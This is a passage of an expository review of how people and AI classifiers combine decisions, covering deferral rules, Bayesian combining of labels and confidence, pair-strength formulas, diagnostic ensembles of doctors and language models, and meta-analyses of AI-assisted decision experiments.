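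A company could also send analysts a small random sample of the purchases the model would normally decide alone. If analysts review 500 purchases a day, reserving 50 places for random ones would take a tenth of their time and produce about 18,000 labels a year across all kinds of purchase. This wouldn't solve the related problem of *selective labels*, which Leitão and colleagues raise. If an analyst declines a purchase, nobody finds out whether it was fraudulent. Medical data sometimes include later outcomes. The British mammograms came with 39 months of follow-up, which revealed cancers that the readers had missed.

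The second objection is that joint training makes the classifier useless on the cases it defers, so it can't advise the analysts on them or take over when the analysts are away. Suppose that in the X-ray example joint training raises the AI's accuracy on ordinary X-rays from 95% to 96% but lowers it on unusual ones from 60% to 50%. The system then gets 768 + 170 = 938 X-rays right instead of 930 when the person is present, but the AI alone gets 768 + 100 = 868 right instead of 880 when the person is absent. The jointly trained classifier is still better on average unless the person is absent more than 40% of the time, but a hospital may care more about its worst days than about the average.

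There are several ways to limit the damage. Mozannar and colleagues add a loss term, with an adjustable weight, that rewards the classifier for being right on every case, including those it will defer. Madras and colleagues mention training the classifier without any influence from the deferral decision. Leitão and colleagues favour staged training, which leaves the classifier intact and available as a backup.

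Their third objection is that staff leave, learn and change their habits, and each person has limited hours. If one analyst is the best at everything, the ideal rule sends that analyst every deferred case, but a sensible manager would save that analyst for the cases the others are most likely to get wrong. Learning how each analyst performs also takes a lot of staff time, because if all five members of a team reviewed every deferred case, they would get through only a fifth as many as if they divided the cases among themselves.

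Replacing one qualified person with another may be less of a problem. When Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on British readers whose decisions it hadn't trained on, it improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every reader. The average gains were 5.4 percentage points in sensitivity and 0.9 in specificity. But those readers worked in the same screening programme, so the result is little evidence of what would happen in a hospital that replaces specialists with trainees. The limit on hours is easier to handle for a single reviewer, because the exact method of Mozannar and colleagues can cap the share of cases deferred. Dividing the work within a team requires assigning many cases at once, which a rule applied to one case at a time can't do.

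Leitão and colleagues also warn that deferral can make a system less fair. In a test by Mozannar and Sontag on offensive tweets, the classifier wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English at a rate 22.6 percentage points higher than other harmless tweets. For a simulated person the difference was 3 points. When the researchers combined the two by comparing their confidence, the difference rose to 44.9 points. An organisation therefore has to measure fairness on the final labels, because the combined system can be unfair even when the figures for the model and the staff are each acceptable.

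## Joint decisions computed by a rule

Deferral uses only one of the two judgements on each case, and sometimes neither is enough on its own. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) describes a task with four equally common classes, which two yes-or-no features together identify exactly. The model sees only one feature and the person sees only the other. In a medical version, the features could be a blood test result and a recent trip abroad.

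| Illness | Blood test (seen by the model) | Recent trip (known to the person) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Negative | No |
| B | Positive | No |
| C | Negative | Yes |
| D | Positive | Yes |

After a positive blood test, the model can narrow the illness down to B or D, and a person who hears about a trip can narrow it down to C or D. Each then has to guess and is right half the time. Any system that uses the blood test to decide whose answer to follow is also right half the time. If the two guess independently, both are wrong for a quarter of patients, so even a perfect choice between their answers would be right only 75% of the time.

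Combining the two answers gives the correct diagnosis for every patient. If the model answers B, the test was positive, and if the person answers C, the patient has travelled. When they give these two answers, the illness must be D, although neither named it. A rule that combines answers can therefore be more accurate than a perfect choice between them, which Ferrario proved is impossible for a system that can only choose.

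Real people and models share much more of their evidence, and the gains are smaller. Pugnana and colleagues also trained networks to combine a chest X-ray with a doctor's input, using about 4,400 images that at least three doctors had checked for four conditions. They simulated one doctor's healthy-or-not label by drawing at random from the doctors' opinions. With this label as input, combining was about as accurate as deferral, and neither did much better than the simulated doctor alone. When the input was the share of doctors who reported each condition, combining was up to about 5% more accurate than deferral, but it beat both the doctor and the model only when the AI decided at most 5% of the images alone.

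This suggests that a label alone leaves out much of what a person could contribute. But the shares combined several doctors' opinions, so part of the gain may come from having more doctors.

### From two answers to one probability

Kerrigan and colleagues derive their combining rule from Bayes' theorem, which gives

P(class | person's label, model's output) ∝ P(person's label | class, model's output) × P(class | model's output).

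The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results for all the classes still have to be scaled to add up to 1. The last factor is the model's calibrated probability for the class. The factor before it is hard to estimate, because it requires knowing how the person labels images for every possible output of the model. Kerrigan and colleagues therefore assume that, among images of the same true class, the person's label doesn't depend on the model's output. That leaves P(person's label | class), which comes from a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the person gives each label to each class. If the person gives label i, the rule is

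P(class j) = φ_ij × m_j / (sum of φ_ik × m_k over all classes k),

where m_j is the model's calibrated probability for class j and φ_ij is the chance that the person says i when the class is j.

Suppose the model gives a photograph a probability of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog, and the person says "dog". This person says "dog" for 90% of dogs and 20% of cats.

| | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 0.7 | 0.3 |
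| Chance that the person says "dog" | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Product divided by the total, 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

The combined answer is "dog", with a probability of 0.66. The two products are equal when the model's probability for "cat" is about 0.82, and above that the combined answer is "cat" even if the person says "dog". A weighted vote between two members can't take the model's confidence into account in this way.

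If this person always says either "cat" or "dog", they say "cat" for 80% of cats and only 10% of dogs, so their "cat" label is stronger evidence than their "dog" label. When they say "cat", the combined answer is "cat" unless the model's probability for cat is below about 0.11.

The rule also solves the puzzle of the four illnesses. After a positive test, the model splits its probability equally between B and D. The person never answers C when the illness is B, so when the person answers C, the rule assigns all the probability to D.

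Overconfident scores can make the person's label useless. If the model had given the photograph 0.99 for cat, the products would be 0.198 for cat and 0.009 for dog, and the person's label couldn't have changed the answer. Kerrigan and colleagues showed this by making one model's scores more or less extreme without changing any of its labels. The combination's error rate approached the model's own as the scores became more extreme, and the person's as they became less extreme. Calibrated scores gave a lower error rate than either the most or the least extreme scores.

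### When the same thing misleads both

The independence assumption lets the rule multiply the two pieces of evidence. The assumption fails when a feature of an image misleads both the person and the model. Suppose the photograph shows a cat with an unusually long muzzle. Among cats that look this doglike to the model, the person might say "dog" 40% of the time instead of 20%. The product for cat should then be 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, against 0.27 for dog, so the answer should be "cat". The rule instead uses the person's average rate of 20%, so it counts the muzzle twice, once in the model's score and again in the person's label, and answers "dog".

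Kerrigan and colleagues checked how far the assumption holds on two sets of photographs labelled by paid online workers. The first, CIFAR-10H, covers 10,000 of the CIFAR-10 photographs. The second, ImageNet-16H, comes from Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*. They distorted each of 1,200 photographs of 16 kinds of object and animal at four levels of severity, which made 4,800 images. Then 145 people sorted 200 images each and rated their confidence as low, medium or high, producing 28,997 labels, at least six for every image.

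Kerrigan and colleagues measured dependence with the conditional mutual information between the person's labels and the model's, which is 0 if the labels are independent within each true class. It was between 0.03 and 0.04 on CIFAR-10H. On ImageNet-16H it rose from about 0.12 at the mildest distortion to between 0.31 and 0.36 at the most severe. For comparison, the mutual information without separating the classes was between 1.4 and 3. Independence is therefore a good approximation for clear photographs but a poorer one for distorted ones, where the person and the model have to rely on the same few remaining details.

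### Results on distorted photographs

Even on distorted photographs, the rule had a lower error rate than either the person or the model alone. The table gives error rates, in percent, for one person's label combined with VGG-19, a standard image network.

| Distortion level | Person | Model | Combined, using only the model's label | Combined, using its calibrated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
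| 80 | 10.0 | 11.1 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| 95 | 14.1 | 12.6 | 9.0 | 7.9 |
| 110 | 23.0 | 15.5 | 14.1 | 11.6 |
| 125 | 39.8 | 22.1 | 21.9 | 19.6 |

The person helped even at the most severe distortion, where the person made nearly twice as many errors as the model. On CIFAR-10H, the person's error rate was 4.6%, and the four models' rates were 11.3%, 6.1%, 5.0% and 3.3%. Combining the person with each model gave error rates of 3.8%, 2.8%, 2.4% and 2.0%. Combinations that used only the models' labels gained almost nothing on CIFAR-10H, so nearly all of the benefit came from the models' confidence on each photograph.

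Whether the gain justifies the extra work depends on who labels the images now. If the model works alone, people would have to start labelling every image. At the mildest distortion, 1,000 extra labels would prevent about 51 errors, or one for every 20 labels. At the most severe, they would prevent about 24, or one for every 41. If people already label every image, adding the model takes no more of their time and cuts errors at the mildest distortion from about 100 per 1,000 images to 60.

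Kerrigan and colleagues report that the rule can beat both the person and the model after training on as few as ten cases with known answers. Ten cases can't fill in a confusion matrix for 16 classes, which has 256 entries. The method therefore starts by assuming that the person is about as accurate as the model was on its training images, with mistakes spread evenly over the wrong classes, and adjusts this assumption as cases come in. It would probably need more cases for a person who is much better or worse than the model. Kerrigan and colleagues also have a version that learns without correct answers but needs more of the person's labels.

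Steyvers and colleagues built a more elaborate rule that drops the independence assumption. In their model, the person and the network each have a hidden score for every class, and the correct class tends to get a higher score. The two sets of scores can be correlated. The person usually chooses the class with the highest score, and reports high confidence if that score is high. Fitting the model to images with known answers estimates the correlation and how skilled the person and the network each are. The fitted model can then calculate the most probable class of a new image.

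They tested which kinds of information the rule needs by removing them. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over pairings of a person with each of five networks. The first row comes from Kerrigan and colleagues' analysis of the same data.

| | Level 80 | Level 95 | Level 110 | Level 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 90.0 | 85.9 | 77.0 | 60.2 |
| Pair, labels only | 89.5 | 85.8 | 76.9 | 63.6 |
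| Pair, everything except the network's scores | 91.1 | 88.3 | 82.3 | 70.1 |
| Pair, everything except the person's confidence | 92.8 | 90.2 | 84.4 | 73.8 |
| Pair, everything except typical confusions | 92.7 | 89.9 | 84.1 | 72.2 |
| Pair, everything | 93.3 | 90.6 | 85.0 | 74.8 |

"Typical confusions" means the classes each member tends to mix up, the same kind of information as in the confusion matrix. The network's scores matter most. Without them, the pair does 2.2 to 4.7 percentage points worse. Without the person's confidence, it does only 0.4 to 1.0 points worse. This may be partly because the network scores all 16 classes while the person rates only the class they chose. Still, asking people how sure they are takes little time, and Steyvers and colleagues recommend it as a simple way to improve a pair.

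### The strength of a pair

The model of Steyvers and colleagues also gives a formula for how well a pair can possibly do. A member's *strength* is the gap between its average score for the correct class and its average score for a wrong one, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the person has strength s_H, the network has strength s_M, and their scores have correlation ρ, then the ideal combination is exactly as accurate as a single classifier of strength r, where

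r² = (s_H² + s_M² − 2ρ × s_H × s_M) / (1 − ρ²).

With two classes, a classifier of strength r is right with probability Φ(r/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With more classes, accuracy is lower at the same strength, but it always increases with strength.

The formula is easier to interpret if we call the stronger member's strength s and the weaker member's w, and rearrange it:

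r² = s² + (w − ρs)² / (1 − ρ²).

The last term is a square divided by a positive number, so it can't be negative. An ideal combination is therefore never worse than its better member. It is better unless the weaker member's strength equals the correlation times the stronger member's strength (w = ρs).

Take members with strengths of 2 and 1. On a task with two classes, they are right 92.1% and 76.0% of the time.

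| Correlation | w − ρs | r² | Pair's strength | Pair's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 2.24 | 94.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 4.375 | 2.09 | 93.0% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 2.00 | 92.1% |
| 0.8 | −0.6 | 5 | 2.24 | 94.3% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the weaker member's score is half the stronger member's score plus unrelated noise, so it adds no information. At a correlation of 0.2, the weaker member's score adds a little information.

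In the last row, surprisingly, a higher correlation makes the pair better again. The weaker member's score now consists mostly of noise that the stronger member shares. Subtracting part of the weaker score from the stronger one removes some of that noise, just as a microphone pointed at traffic can help remove traffic noise from a recording. The rule would then have to count the weaker member's opinion against the class they favour. A hospital shouldn't rely on this, because it requires an accurate estimate of the correlation and doctors would find it hard to accept.

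The guarantee also depends on knowing the strengths and the correlation. It doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, which concerns a fixed rule applied to every possible population. A rule with poor estimates or too little information can do worse than the better member of the pair. In the table of accuracies above, pairs that used only labels were slightly less accurate than the person alone at the three milder levels of distortion.

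### A person, a machine, or another of the same kind

Steyvers and colleagues define complementarity more strictly than most researchers do. They require a person and a machine together to be more accurate than either a pair of people or a pair of machines. This test is useful to an organisation that can afford a second opinion and has to decide whether to get it from a person or a machine.

Mixed pairs have an advantage because their scores are less correlated. In the main analysis, the correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, 0.7 between two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 between two networks. If both members have strength s, the formula simplifies to

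r = s × √(2 / (1 + ρ)).

Two people with a correlation of 0.7 have a combined strength of 1.08s, while a person and an equally strong network with a correlation of 0.4 reach 1.20s.

The advantage disappears if one member is much weaker. Under the formula, with these correlations, the weaker member needs at least 79% of the stronger one's strength for the mixed pair to beat two copies of the stronger kind. For example, if a model is right 92% of the time on a task with two classes, a person has to be right about 87% of the time to be a better partner for it than a second, similar model. If the person's and the model's scores were uncorrelated, 42% would be enough.

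Steyvers and colleagues' data fit this pattern across 320 comparisons, which varied the distortion, the networks, and how much training the networks had on distorted images. Mixed pairs did best only in a fairly narrow range where the person and the network were about equally accurate. Within that range, a network less accurate than a person could still be a better partner for that person than a second person. AlexNet, one of the networks, was sometimes too inaccurate for this.

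A mixed pair outside the band can still beat both of its members. A clinic with one radiologist and one model needs to consider whether two radiologists would do better only if it can hire another. The correlations were measured on paid online workers and older image networks, so the clinic would have to measure its own.

### A disputed limit

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) claim in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that combining a person's and a model's answers cannot help in many cases. According to their theorem, if the error correlation between the two is at or above a threshold, ρ*, no rule based on their answers and confidence can beat the better of them. Error correlation measures the extent to which the person and the model are wrong on the same cases, whereas the correlation in Steyvers and colleagues' formula is between hidden scores.

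The argument starts from cases where the person and the model disagree on a yes-or-no question. If their errors overlap heavily, they rarely disagree, and when they do, both are usually unsure. Their confidence is then a poor guide to which of them is right, so a rule can do no better than always side with the more accurate one. Heavy overlap plausibly reduces the gain from combining their answers, but the claim that it makes a gain impossible depends on the threshold.

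When the person and the model are equally accurate, with accuracy a, the published formula for the threshold reduces to

ρ* ≈ a² / (1 − a).

At 80% accuracy, this gives 0.64 / 0.2 = 3.2, which sets no limit because a correlation can't exceed 1. But the paper's written explanation gives a threshold of 0.8 at that accuracy. A footnote restricts the formula to members who are barely better than chance, where it gives about 0.5. Above about 62% accuracy, it gives more than 1. The written explanation is also inconsistent, because the paper says that nearly perfect members need an error correlation near zero, but a threshold equal to their accuracy would be close to 1.

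The theorem is also hard to reconcile with the formula for the strength of a pair. Two equally strong members gain something at every correlation below 1, because √(2 / (1 + ρ)) is then greater than 1. If both are right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no task and their error correlation is 0.8, the ideal gain is only about a quarter of a percentage point.

Guo and colleagues tested their threshold on 4,000 person-and-model pairs from ImageNet-16H. The 2,153 pairs below it gained 4.2 percentage points on average, and the 1,847 pairs at or above it gained 0.3, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.2 to 0.8. The second result is equally consistent with an impossibility theorem and with a small positive gain. How they counted the pairs is also unclear, since 145 people and 20 models make only 2,900 pairs unless some are counted more than once.

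Guo and colleagues also claim that the threshold shrinks as the number of classes grows, to about 0.19 for 16 classes. In the model of Steyvers and colleagues, the number of classes affects how accurate a pair is but not whether it beats its better member. The two papers measure correlation differently, which may explain some of the conflict. Guo and colleagues refer to an extended version of their paper for the full derivation, and the impossibility claim is unsettled until somebody reconciles that derivation with the published formula. A hospital that finds a high error correlation should expect a small gain from combining decisions, and should test for a gain before ruling it out.

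### Forecasting the results of neuroscience experiments

In Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, the combining rule is an ordinary logistic regression, which can include any number of people and models. For a choice between two options, each member contributes a signed number. Its size is the member's confidence, and it is positive if they chose the first option and negative if they chose the second. The rule then calculates

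log-odds of the first option = β₀ + β_H × x_H + β_M × x_M,

where x_H and x_M are the signed confidences of the person and the model. The weights, β, come from past cases and are larger for members whose confident answers are usually right.

Suppose β₀ is 0, β_H is 0.8 and β_M is 0.5. An expert chooses the first option with a confidence of 3, and the model chooses the second with a confidence of 2. The log-odds are 0.8 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 1.4, which gives a probability of 0.80 for the first option. If the expert's confidence had been only 1, the log-odds would have been −0.2 and the rule would have selected the second option.

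Yáñez and colleagues tested the rule on forecasts of experimental results. They paired each of 100 abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* with a version in which GPT-4 had changed the findings, for example from a decrease to an increase. The task was to pick the real abstract, and the data included 503 judgements by 171 neuroscience experts. Three sizes of Llama 2 did the same task by choosing the version with the lower perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. The difference in perplexity between the two versions served as the model's confidence.

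The models were slightly more accurate than the experts, but adding an expert improved all seven possible teams of one, two or three models. Adding an expert to a single model also helped more than adding a second model. When the researchers replaced every confidence with 1, so that only the choices counted, the teams became less accurate and adding an expert no longer always helped.

The experts' confidence was informative mainly when it was high. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) report that experts were right 63.2% of the time when their confidence was low, 66.5% when moderate and 81.9% when high. Their overall accuracy was about 70%. A rule that weighted all their answers equally would give the least confident third too much weight and the most confident answers too little.

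Confidence wasn't always useful, though. On the most distorted ImageNet-16H images, adding a person again improved every team of one or two networks, but the mixed teams did equally well without using confidence, and pairs of networks did better without it. Yáñez and colleagues explain that the networks' scores were bunched near the top of the scale, so they were little help in telling right answers from wrong ones. Kerrigan and colleagues' rule benefited from one network's probabilities on the same images, but they calibrated the probabilities first and used those for all 16 classes.

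The simple regression was also more accurate than the elaborate model of Steyvers and colleagues on the neuroscience task. It runs in seconds, while the earlier version of the paper estimated that the elaborate model would take 12 to 13 days. One possible reason for the difference in accuracy is that the elaborate model requires confidence to be expressed in a few coarse levels, which discards detail.

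There is good evidence that experts add something to these models, but it may not carry over to better ones. Yáñez and colleagues chose models only a little better than the experts, because a much better model might gain nothing from a partner. They also chose the test items on which the gap was smallest. The statistical tests compare teams that share the same experts and models, so they make the result look more certain than 100 test items can justify.

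### Diagnoses from groups of doctors and language models

Combining human and AI answers is harder when the possible answers aren't fixed in advance. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. Doctors had submitted 40,762 responses, each listing one or more possible diagnoses in order. Zöller and colleagues asked five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for their five most probable diagnoses in the same cases.

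First, software matched every answer to an entry in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary, so that different names for one disease counted as the same diagnosis. Each diagnosis then received a score from everyone who listed it:

score = weight of the doctor or model / position in their list.

The weights reflected accuracy on a separate set of cases. Each model had its own weight, but all the doctors shared one, because many had diagnosed only a few cases. The diagnosis with the highest total came first in the combined list.

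Suppose a model with a weight of 1 lists a pulmonary embolism first and pneumonia second, and a doctor with a weight of 0.8 lists pneumonia first and heart failure second. Pneumonia scores 1/2 + 0.8 = 1.3, the embolism scores 1, and heart failure scores 0.4. Pneumonia comes first even though the model, the more accurate member, ranked the embolism higher. The rule doesn't use anyone's stated confidence, but the order of each list provides some of the same information.

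Four of the five models were more accurate than the average doctor, and all five models combined did better than 85% of the doctors. Adding one doctor to any single model still improved the result. Adding the best or second-best model to a group of doctors helped more than adding another doctor. Even the weakest model, which was worse than the average doctor, generally improved a group slightly.

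The doctors helped because they recognised some of the diseases that the models missed. The table shows how often a doctor, or a group of five doctors, had the correct diagnosis anywhere in their list. The ranges cover the five models.

| | All cases | Cases the model missed |
|---|---|---|
| One doctor | 51% | 30–38% |
| Five doctors combined | 78% | 55–65% |

The models missed between 34% and 54% of the cases. Even for a model that missed only 34%, a single doctor would therefore have named the right disease where the model didn't in at least 10% of all cases. But the doctors did much worse on the cases the models missed than overall, so the doctors' errors were far from independent of the models' errors.

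The large number of possible diagnoses makes up for some of this overlap. On a yes-or-no question, two members who are both wrong always give the same answer, so no rule based on their answers alone can detect the error. SNOMED CT lists more than 83,000 disorders, so wrong diagnoses often differ and split the score, while correct ones add up. Zöller and colleagues found that a doctor and a model were less likely to agree on their first diagnosis when both were wrong than they were overall. Two models agreed more often than a doctor and a model did, especially on wrong diagnoses, so a second model is a less useful check than a doctor.

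The size of the benefit in a real clinic is uncertain. The platform's editors chose cases partly for their educational value, so everyday illnesses were probably underrepresented. Zöller and colleagues consider the gains they measured an upper limit for clinical practice. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* adds that a correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee the best treatment. The study's models are now old, and the best of them gained the least from an added doctor, so the benefit may be smaller with today's models.

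Groups of doctors are expensive too, especially if each doctor has to diagnose every patient separately. Zöller and colleagues suggest that future research explore a cheaper arrangement, in which one doctor and a group of models diagnose the case and a second doctor joins only if they disagree or the first doctor is unsure. The second doctor would never see a case where the first doctor and the models confidently agreed on the wrong disease, so the arrangement works best for problems where such agreement is rare.

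## What experiments with advised people show on average

Only an experiment can show what people do once they have seen the AI's answer. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 such experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Out of 5,126 papers, they kept those that measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well the two did together. The experiments produced 370 results, because many had several conditions or measures of success.

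On average, the teams did better than people alone (augmentation) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone, so they did not achieve complementarity.

### How to read the averages

The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, error and quality. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to an effect size called Hedges' g:

g = (team's average − baseline's average) / standard deviation across participants,

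with a small correction for experiments with few participants. A g of 0 means that the team and the baseline did equally well. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If participants' accuracies had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 would put the team 2.3 points below the baseline.

The table gives the main averages, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

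| Experiments | Effect sizes | Team against the better member | Team against people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| AI stronger than people | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | 0.74 (0.63 to 0.85) |
| People stronger than AI | 121 | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) | 0.40 (0.25 to 0.54) |
| Yes-or-no answers | 132 | −0.53 (−0.76 to −0.31) | 0.56 (0.40 to 0.72) |
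| Several categories | 180 | 0.11 (−0.17 to 0.39) | 0.70 (0.52 to 0.88) |

Results vary so much that the average is a poor forecast for any particular team. Of the 315 effect sizes from decision tasks scored by accuracy, 140 (44%) showed complementarity, meaning that the team was more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. Some of those leads were small enough to be chance.

Hedges' g also depends on how many cases each participant judged. Some experiments used 500 images and others only 15. If people are right about 80% of the time, chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points over 15 images and less than 2 points over 500. The same gain in accuracy can therefore produce a much smaller g in an experiment with fewer images.

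The baseline is also slightly too high, because whichever member scores higher in an experiment has probably been a little lucky. With 50 people in each group and two equally good members, this would lower g by at most about 0.08, so it can't explain the whole shortfall of 0.23.

The figure of 0.64 may also be too high because some small experiments with disappointing results may never have been published. Small experiments tended to report larger gains over people alone than large ones did. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such pattern when they compared the person and AI together with whichever of the two did better alone.

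### Why the result depends on who is stronger

Teams beat both the person alone and the AI alone by 0.46 when people were stronger than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. People still gained more from the AI's advice when it was stronger than they were (0.74) than when it was weaker (0.40), as the last column of the table shows.

The sign changes because the baseline changes. When the AI is stronger than the person, the team has to make up the AI's whole lead before it can outperform the AI alone. Adding 0.74 and 0.54 suggests that this lead was about 1.3 standard deviations and that the teams closed a little over half of it. The sum is rough because Vaccaro and colleagues estimated the two averages separately.

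Teams beat the AI alone by 0.87 on questions with several categories but did slightly worse than the AI on yes-or-no questions. The AI was probably the weaker member more often when there were more categories, which may explain this difference too. On average, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a reliable difference.

### Do stronger people choose better whom to trust?

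Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to follow the AI. Malone says in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that a person who outperforms the AI is probably also better than the AI at knowing which of them to trust.

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) describes experiments on three tasks with 225 participants. The interface, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy were the same throughout.

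| Task | AI alone | People alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

These accuracies allow a rough test of the explanation. It assumes that the two members' errors were independent, and that a team was right whenever both members would have been right alone and wrong whenever both would have been wrong. The team's accuracy then depends on how often it chose correctly when only one member was right. By this estimate, only one member was right on 48% of the hotel reviews, and the teams chose correctly on 60% of those, compared with 69% for always siding with the AI. For the birds, only one member was right on 36% of the images, and the teams chose correctly on 86% of those, compared with 61% for always siding with the person.

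The conclusion holds even if the errors were not independent. However much they overlapped, the bird teams chose correctly at least 78% of the time and the hotel teams at most 78%.

People judging hotel reviews were barely more accurate than a coin toss, so they had little basis for overruling the AI. They would have been most accurate if they had always followed its answer.

Campagner and colleagues analysed seven clinical studies. In the four where the AI was stronger, clinicians settled between 49% and 56% of their disagreements with it correctly. In the three where the clinicians were stronger, they settled between 58% and 86% correctly. Part of this gap comes from the clinicians' habit of keeping their own answers, which works better when those answers are usually right. If they had kept their own answers just as often but at random, they would have settled 43% to 47% correctly where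 the AI was stronger and 49% to 52% where the clinicians were stronger. The habit therefore explains about 6 points of the average 18-point gap.

The remaining 12 points support the explanation, with some reservations. The highest figure comes from a study with only 97 disagreements, and the clinicians who graded ulcerative colitis outperformed their AI but chose only slightly better than habit alone would predict.

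People can make a team more accurate by getting better at judging when to trust the AI, even if they don't get better at the task itself, such as recognising birds. Cabrera and colleagues gave some participants descriptions of how the AI performed on particular kinds of cases. The descriptions could raise a team's accuracy, both by helping people notice the AI's failures and by making them rely on it more where it was more accurate.

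These experiments largely don't test Malone's stronger claim, that the person chooses better than the AI would, because the AI almost never made the choice.

### What the average leaves out

In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The average of −0.23 is therefore evidence about advised people and has very little bearing on deferral or combining rules.

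Only three experiments assigned sub-tasks to the person and the AI in advance. Their four effect sizes averaged 0.22 against the better member, but the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so they settle nothing. They also tested quite different arrangements:

| Arrangement | Person | AI | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical therapists comment on features of a patient, then the AI makes the assessment | 75% | 87% | 93% |
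| The AI classifies some images and passes the rest to a person | 67% | 75% | 84% |
| The AI drafts a summary and a person edits it (quality out of 7) | 5.8 | 4.7 | 5.5 |

The image system uses deferral. Its AI learned to predict both the correct answers and people's answers. It classified an image itself when it was more confident than it expected the person to be, and left the rest to the person. The system beat the better of the two working alone by 9 percentage points, a better result than most advised people achieved, although one experiment can't establish how well deferral works in general.

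Vaccaro and colleagues also point out that a team slightly less accurate than the AI may still be worth having if the person prevents a few disastrous mistakes.

### Learning from the correct answers

Most participants had little chance to learn how good the AI was. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) examined how the same 74 studies were designed. A typical participant attended one session, had no practice and judged about 30 cases without finding out which answers were correct. Only 10 studies gave feedback on the correct answers in any condition, usually after every case.

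Berger and colleagues then compared the results with and without this feedback. The intervals here are 95% credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals.

| Conditions | Effect sizes | Team against the better member |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
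| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Overall, feedback was associated with an estimated increase of 0.34, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.69. The evidence for any difference is weak because the data favour models that include an effect of feedback over models without one by a factor of only 2.4.

The evidence for an effect of feedback is much stronger where the AI explained its answers. The estimated difference in that case is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94, and the data are 21 times as likely if feedback has an effect as if it has none. Where the AI gave no explanation, feedback made no clear difference. A plausible reason is that people can see from an explanation which details the AI relied on, and can learn from feedback whether relying on those details worked. Without feedback, an explanation may only make a wrong answer more persuasive.

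This remains a correlation, because none of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others to measure its effect. The studies with feedback may have had better results because of their tasks or their participants. Berger and colleagues list only four of the ten studies with feedback as including explanations, and all 24 effect sizes in the last row come from those four. They also repeated the analysis, adding the original study's other factors one at a time, and the direction of the results stayed the same in all 12 models. But adjusting for one factor at a time can't rule out that a combination of factors, or one that nobody recorded, explains the difference.

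In three datasets that recorded every decision in order, participants came to agree more with a better-performing AI over time, but only when they had informative signals about when the AI was likely to be right. Most published results are averages over the whole session, so they may hide this kind of learning.

Feedback is harder to provide at work than in a laboratory. A radiologist may learn only months later, or never, whether a shadow was cancer. A hospital could instead train its staff on old cases with known answers. To measure the benefit, it could train a random half of the staff first and compare them with the rest.

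### Did participants know enough to decide well?

Researchers often conclude that people trust an AI too much or too little. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that this conclusion is justified only if a perfectly rational participant could have worked out the best decision from what the researchers provided.

Their main example is an experiment about booking flights. Participants gain $0.50 for booking a flight that leaves on time and lose $1 for booking one that is delayed. If they don't book, they lose $0.50 when the flight is on time and gain $0.80 when it is delayed. If p is the probability of a delay, booking is better when

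0.5 × (1 − p) − 1 × p > −0.5 × (1 − p) + 0.8 × p,

which means when p is below about 36%. Somebody who thinks a delay is 40% likely is right not to book, even though the flight will probably leave on time. A researcher who simply checked the decision against the outcome would usually mark it as a mistake.

Participants also need enough information to estimate p. Suppose the AI predicts a delay, and participants know only that it is 80% accurate for both delayed and on-time flights. If 10% of all flights are delayed, the chance that this flight will be delayed is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) ≈ 31%, and they should book. If half of all flights are delayed, the chance is 80%, and they shouldn't. A participant who doesn't know how common delays are has to guess, and a wrong guess isn't evidence of a bias towards or against the AI.

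Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021. The objection could apply to 39 of them, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 gave participants enough information to identify the best decision in at least one condition, and 3 of those did so in only some conditions. Many studies also paid participants by one standard and judged them by another, or paid everyone the same however well they did.

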